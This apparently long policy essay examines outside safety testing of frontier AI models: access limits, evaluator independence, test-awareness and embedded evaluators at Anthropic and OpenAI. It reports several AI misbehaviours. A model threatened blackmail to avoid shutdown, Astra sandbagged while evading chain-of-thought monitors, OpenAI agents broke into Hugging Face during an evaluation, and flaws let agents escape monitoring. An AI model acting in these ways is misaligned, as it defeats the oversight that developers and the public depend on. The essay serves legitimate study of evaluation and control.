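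The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, an auditor could earn it by measuring properly, because the second team was measuring the same thing. If the assessment depends on judgment, a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator rewards guessing what that evaluator will say. An evaluator could also lose the bonus by finding a danger that the other missed. A regulator could instead test evaluators on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw, much as mammography inspectors use a phantom with a known number of specks, and pay more to those who find the flaw. However, an evaluator who is good at finding planted flaws may still miss a kind that nobody has thought to plant.

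## Outside testing of frontier AI models before release

Gujarat could assign its pollution auditors at random because a court had made the audits compulsory, but frontier AI developers mostly decide whether outsiders test their models, which outsiders, and for how long. Non-profit testers include METR, which measures how much models can do without human help, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and SecureBio, which looks for dangerous knowledge of biology. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models. Some of these evaluators publish their findings and are frank about their conflicts of interest. Their main weakness is that only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model, and that access often lasts about a week.

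### METR's early pilots

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for AI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Her group started inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became METR in December 2023. It had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took its work on these models for an audit.

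METR has said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations. A confidentiality agreement covered everything, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their choice). They also never saw the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving some problems and could handle longer texts.

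Evaluators have since gained the right to publish in many cases, and somewhat better access. The decision to release still belongs to the developer.

### An engagement with OpenAI

Developers usually initiate outside testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or hire one. Developers' written commitments also leave them much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use outside testers of its safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm safety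 claims and add expertise. An employee of the research group Palisade told a reporter for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the access SecureBio had before OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI provided several versions of the model, including the likely release version, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. It also supplied a "railfree" variant, which lacked the training that teaches a model to refuse. Without such a variant, an evaluator may see only refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of Sol, but SecureBio chose the methods.

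SecureBio tested Sol on four sets of difficult questions and three sets of longer tasks to carry out with software, and its biologists questioned the railfree variant. On niche questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, Sol scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than OpenAI's previous flagship. One task was to design genetic sequences that would evade the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. The likely release version refused, but the railfree variant usually evaded one commercial check, using a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient.

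The developer then reviews the draft. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information, which it removes from the public version, but does not let them conceal poor performance. It tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. METR had none of these rights in its pilots.

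The least flattering result came from SecureBio, which tested Sol's safeguards after its limited release. Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent. It answered 99 per cent of the safe prompts correctly. It would have been better to know the refusal rate before release, although the first users were organisations that OpenAI trusted. SecureBio published the figure and still got to test OpenAI's next flagship, Astra. An awkward finding therefore does not always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer, though one case is little evidence of how much criticism a developer will accept.

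### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose chair works at the non-profit Transluce, publishes a standard, AEF-1, that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. SecureBio helped develop it, as did METR staff, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough access to assess "the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). An evaluator testing whether a model can help with a weapon therefore needs different access from one testing whether its filters work. SecureBio asks for one version as close as possible to the public release and another without safety filters or safety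 training.

The standard says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for testing substantially novel systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls the same period appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods.

The rules on independence cover conflicts of interest and control of the analysis. SecureBio applies them by refusing any funding that depends on its results, choosing its own methods and keeping control of what it writes. The rules on disclosure call for transparent methods and results, so SecureBio reports which tests it ran, which model versions it tested and how long it had. It withholds details that could help someone make a weapon. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives evaluators similar advice, including to report their uncertainty.

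AEF-1 is voluntary and binds the evaluator, who has much less power than the developer. The phrase "often necessary" is also weak, so an evaluator can accept a much shorter period and disclose it, as SecureBio did with Astra. Disclosure is still useful, because a reader who knows that the testers had four days can give less weight to a reassuring result. In hospital accreditation, by contrast, patients had little way of knowing how closely the inspectors had looked.

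### Four days with Astra

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it would expand its safety testing and that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on its own scale. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI and SecureBio had agreed on five business days for the biology tests. In its disclosure, which NPR reported, SecureBio said it had received four and had reduced the scope of its assessment. It also cited the standard's figure of 20.

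NPR does not list the tests that SecureBio dropped. The assessment of Sol included seven sets of automated tests and a manual examination by biologists, so there was a lot to cut. Automated tests can run in parallel overnight, but close questioning by experts is harder to shorten. It is also the part most likely to reveal a danger that nobody had written a test for. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's AI institute advises evaluators who are short of time to work out first which results would matter to a decision. This advice is sensible, but it assumes the evaluator already knows roughly where the danger lies.

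Four days was short even by recent standards. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled from public documents with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. Developers often disclose no figure, so those listed may not be typical.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
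| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US institute | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US institute | 1 week |
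| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

None of these evaluators had 20 business days. METR came closest, receiving GPT-5 four weeks before release. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, including six weekdays, and fewer weekdays with Astra, a more capable model.

Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators given three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model show its full ability, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Their results therefore tend to underestimate the danger. Apollo Research expected that developing the experiments it needed for Claude Opus 4.6 would take a significant amount of time, so it declined to give a formal assessment. This avoided the risk of wrongly passing the model, but Anthropic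 released it without Apollo's assessment.

Developers have some good reasons for short tests. An outsider with deep access could leak trade secrets or details of how to get round safeguards, and even the probabilities a model assigns to each word can reveal something about its design. Engineers have to supervise the access, and a long test may delay a launch. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that evaluators end up testing a version the public never uses. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks, for instance by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts. The objection that the model may change seems the strongest, but an evaluator could start on an early version and keep a few days for the final one, and OpenAI already gives SecureBio several versions.

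OpenAI could also point out that it tested Astra extensively itself. In *Path to Astra*, published before the release, it promised to share details of its safety, security and alignment tests. This is a fair defence of the model, but it does little to defend the outside check, which exists so that others don't have to rely on the developer's own work.

The simplest explanation for short tests is that AI companies have more bargaining power than evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without an agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats.

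Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff to explain what they are looking at. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with independent safety organisations. Whatever the reason for the firings, one of the two reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders, and an evaluator with four days does not have time to wait for answers.

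### METR's funding and personal ties

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it gets free use of their models, and has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Few of the auditors and accreditors in other industries have described their position so plainly.

In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. METR could probably pay for much of the computing it now gets free, which would make it more independent. But it cannot buy early access to a model, and no donor can replace that access if a developer withdraws it. V in the condition for honest reporting is therefore mainly the value of seeing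 the next model.

Personal ties are harder to remove. METR shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies. It has disclosed that some people directly involved in one evaluation had "close personal relationships" with employees of such companies. Several of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

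These ties could bias METR in either direction. Friendship might make it lenient towards a developer. But some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe, so METR might lose more by missing a danger than by exaggerating one. The two pressures may not cancel out.

The usual defence of such ties is that hardly anyone else can do the work. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. The shortage of experts justifies hiring former employees of AI companies, but it is a weaker reason to let people evaluate a model that a close friend helped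 to build, since METR could give the job to a colleague. METR says it has recently adopted a policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias".

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses which companies pay.

### FrontierMath

The clearest case for disclosing funding early comes from a test unrelated to safety. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Epoch AI did not reveal until after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the test.

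The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark until o3 was announced. Epoch AI then disclosed it in a footnote to the fifth revision of its paper. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known about the funding, and most had assumed that only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced its score.

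Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the funding. In its defence, he said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI had kept a separate set private so that it could test models independently. However, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, described the private set as one that "we are developing". He said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on that set.

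The episode did damage because outsiders could not rule out cheating by OpenAI, although nothing here shows that it cheated. A written contract and a finished private test set would have made cheating much easier to rule out. Safety tests can be gamed in the opposite direction, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to refuse exactly those. SecureBio now keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on them with its results on the others. It also withholds solutions, reports only overall scores, and bars companies from training on any of its tests.

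### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded, so they have no fees to lose, but this has not given them more time with the models. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, fewer than SecureBio had with Astra, and CAISI's week was only slightly longer. Like the private evaluators, both have relied on developers' consent.

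The American government has since arranged for longer access, but with less openness. Under a voluntary scheme, officials can receive a model up to 30 days before release, which could allow about 20 business days of testing. Astra went through this review, according to *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra Model Completes Voluntary U.S. Government Safety Review*, a brief news summary that relies on a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The public thus learned from the developer that the review was over. The government has not published the standards it applied, so the public could not tell what would have made Astra fail.

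Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of a model's hacking ability would help hackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts this, but argues that officials should at least disclose which abilities bring a model under the scheme and what evidence they require. Without this information, nobody outside government can check whether the reviewers are lenient, and the value of p in the condition for honest reporting depends on leaks.

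The British institute's best-known recent criticism was of evaluators. In July 2025 it reported that many studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users or developers, relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated their findings. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* compares this criticism with an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed a plan to shut the model down and an extramarital affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Most news coverage failed to explain that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. One of the researchers replied that a deliberately shocking demonstration was a good way to teach people about the risk.

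The institute was reviewing other people's methods, so it did not need early access to anyone's model. A private evaluator could have written the same report, but it would have been criticising its colleagues and perhaps itself. Sacks quickly used the report to argue that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines", a stronger claim than the institute made.

Public bodies also have to follow their governments' priorities. Britain and the United States belong to an international network of AI safety institutes that has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says the network has refocused on the science of measurement, and presents outside evaluation as a way to support "trusted adoption" of AI. Better measurement would help safety too, so the new name does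 not prove that the tests have become weaker. But in September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies presented a voluntary accord that signalled no regulation for now, and Trump praised the companies for their "self-policing". A laboratory under a government with that policy has little to gain from a finding that would delay a release. Auditing has faced similar political pressure: the levy that protects the PCAOB from audit firms did not stop politicians from replacing its board.

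### Models that recognise tests

Testing before release relies on a model behaving as it would in ordinary use, but models can increasingly distinguish the two. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Apollo Research raised the same concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had low rates of deception in tests, possibly because it recognized that it was being tested.

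Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises four tests in five. An evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests (0.2 × 5), and a second evaluator with similar tests will get about the same result. In Gujarat, back-checks caught auditors who under-reported emissions, because the second team measured the true level. Here a back-check would confirm the wrong figure even if both evaluators were honest.

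OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. OpenAI also asked Astra to underperform on purpose without alerting the systems that monitor its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and Astra succeeded. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities could therefore mistake a deliberately poor score for a real limit.

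Astra underperformed when instructed to, and OpenAI does not report that it does so without being told. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. So tests today are most likely to err by making a model look somewhat more careful than it is. The danger grows as models become more capable, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when the error has become serious.

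Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a better model may recognise those too. With access to a model's internals, they can also look for signs of dishonesty in its activations, or train it further to bring out abilities it does not show when asked. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have found problems that were missed in question-and-answer testing. These methods need deeper access and more time, the two things developers have been most reluctant to grant, so models that recognise tests make evaluators more dependent on the companies they are judging. This is one reason some evaluators now want to work inside those companies, with access like an employee's.

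## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. An embedded evaluator can study internal systems, unreleased models and training records for weeks or months, and can question some of the people who built them. That is a large improvement on four days with a model, and such access has already produced findings the public would not otherwise have had. But both companies chose their evaluators, can stop inviting them, and can remove evidence from their reports. Anthropic's terms with METR are clearly better than those OpenAI has offered, though Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence from a METR report in November. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. Those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, yet a review after the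 2008 financial crisis found that they had deferred to the banks.

### Six days on site at OpenAI

Developers had already begun to give outside evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. In March 2026, METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

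The first big test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. METR, as usual, took no payment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had only two days on site at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

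Mother Jones fairly takes this as a sign that the study was incomplete, as the investigators admitted. They still established that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how OpenAI was scoring them than to steal the answers. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

METR and Redwood Research also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their laptops never left the building. The researchers found several ways agents could have escaped monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

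OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose those redactions, so readers could not judge how much the summary left out.

### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access the same day.

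The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, is less demanding. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably meet this pledge by giving SecureBio four days with a model, as OpenAI did with Astra before the accord.

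The companies' promises then had to be written into contracts. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators' staff might take what they learned to a rival. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a later Reuters story carried by CNA, explains the main difficulty: the information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

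### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact what they publish and they may challenge the redactions in public. The top tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

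Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR may report on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing information.

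METR may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The ban on customer data protects people outside the company and probably does little to hinder METR's work. The restriction on architecture matters more because, for example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitoring its chain of thought would become less useful, and METR would have to find that out indirectly.

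SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on its models. SecureBio has a weaker right to publish in this review than in its ordinary testing for OpenAI. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward.

Accenture, a consulting company, is a more surprising choice. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and assess whether they behave as intended. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a business group to sell Claude-based services to large companies, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A serious finding against Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's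 annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could reasonably say it does not depend on Anthropic. But it still has a financial interest in the result, as Andersen did when it sold consulting to Enron. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access, so this conflict matters less for now than it would in the top tier.

### OpenAI's four agreements

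On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Its terms differ from one to the next, and each has a set subject.

Apollo Research has the longest published engagement, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would detect a model planning it. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer.

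METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. METR can examine copies of the model saved during training, records of what the model did, and alerts from the monitoring systems. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

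Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, under terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will report its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard.

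Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is closer to a contractor than an evaluator. It will help to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but the company would be badly placed to judge them afterwards because it would be assessing its own work. Hospital accreditors that sell consulting face the same objection.

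| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | A set subject for each evaluator |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and can ask for others |
| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | From Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
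| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce may explain how this affects their conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings | OpenAI may request delays. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, such periods normally give a company time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. In these assessments, they could also delay a report until after the model it covers has gone on sale.

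The ban on discussing internal-only models is harder to defend, because those are often a company's most capable models and the public has no other way to learn about them. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, and can also bring complaints to it. This gives the committee a chance to notice if managers are hiding bad news, but outsiders will have to trust it to act.

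Apollo's agreement also contains an attestation rule. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and when only a few engineers work on a system, OpenAI could probably guess who said it.

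### Altman's pledge and the dismissals

Critics replied at once that this was not employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

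OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more people and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the pledge so far. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of standards is a reason for caution, but Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it agreed to much broader terms a month earlier. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first job on Amodei's list. thezvi also welcomes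 the agreements as a start, since no law forced OpenAI to make them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will provide some evidence of whether the access is growing.

The disputed dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in the autumn made these limits look worse. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the report on the Hugging Face attack. They have since criticised the November terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching evaluators haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

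OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts of the dismissals could both be true. A company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and, in doing so, punish people for being frank with an evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here without knowing what the three researchers disclosed. Either way, the new contracts give the remaining employees another reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

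### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative result so far comes from a METR study of Anthropic that began before the pledges. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes the study as separate from the company's commitment to embedded evaluators, but it is still a good indication of what embedded access can achieve.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their work came to roughly 140 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

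METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

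METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. If Transluce made a similar discovery at OpenAI, its contract would prevent it from publishing results on the internal models.

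METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, and only someone with access to both versions could have pointed this out.

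METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could state those conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining the speed-up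 would help competitors go faster too, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

McCandlish's argument is serious, because a recipe for faster AI research is among the most sensitive information in the industry. It is also convenient, because the same details are worth a great deal of money, and outsiders cannot tell how far the redactions serve commercial interests. The redactions matter more here than they would in a financial audit, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised this problem before the report came out. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" safety as an auditor verifies accounts. Without settled methods, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. One compromise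 would be to let a second evaluator read the unredacted material and say whether it reached the same conclusion, which would provide a check without publishing any secrets.

None of this suggests that METR has become lenient towards Anthropic, though the November report is a weak test. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but rapid progress may also have appealed to investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Better evidence comes from an earlier review, in May, in which METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the report's reliance on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

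### Resident bank examiners

American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. Amodei cited this as a precedent in his essay, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. The comparison is apt in one way, because a resident examiner sees how a bank makes decisions and does not have to rely on the documents the bank prepares for visitors.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't refuse an examination, choose its examiners or send them home. Regulators can demand its records, order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. METR can see what Anthropic agrees to show it and can publish its opinion. SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because Anthropic could revoke all of METR's authority. That slightly overstates the case, because expelling METR after promising access so publicly would bring Anthropic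 bad publicity. But the publicity would hurt Anthropic less if the public had lost interest by then, whereas a bank examiner's powers do not depend on public attention.

METR also has far fewer people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams whose members rotate.

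METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its work. Bank examiners' findings are generally secret by law, so the public learns little about what they missed or let pass. An evaluator that expects outsiders to read its work has more reason to be careful.

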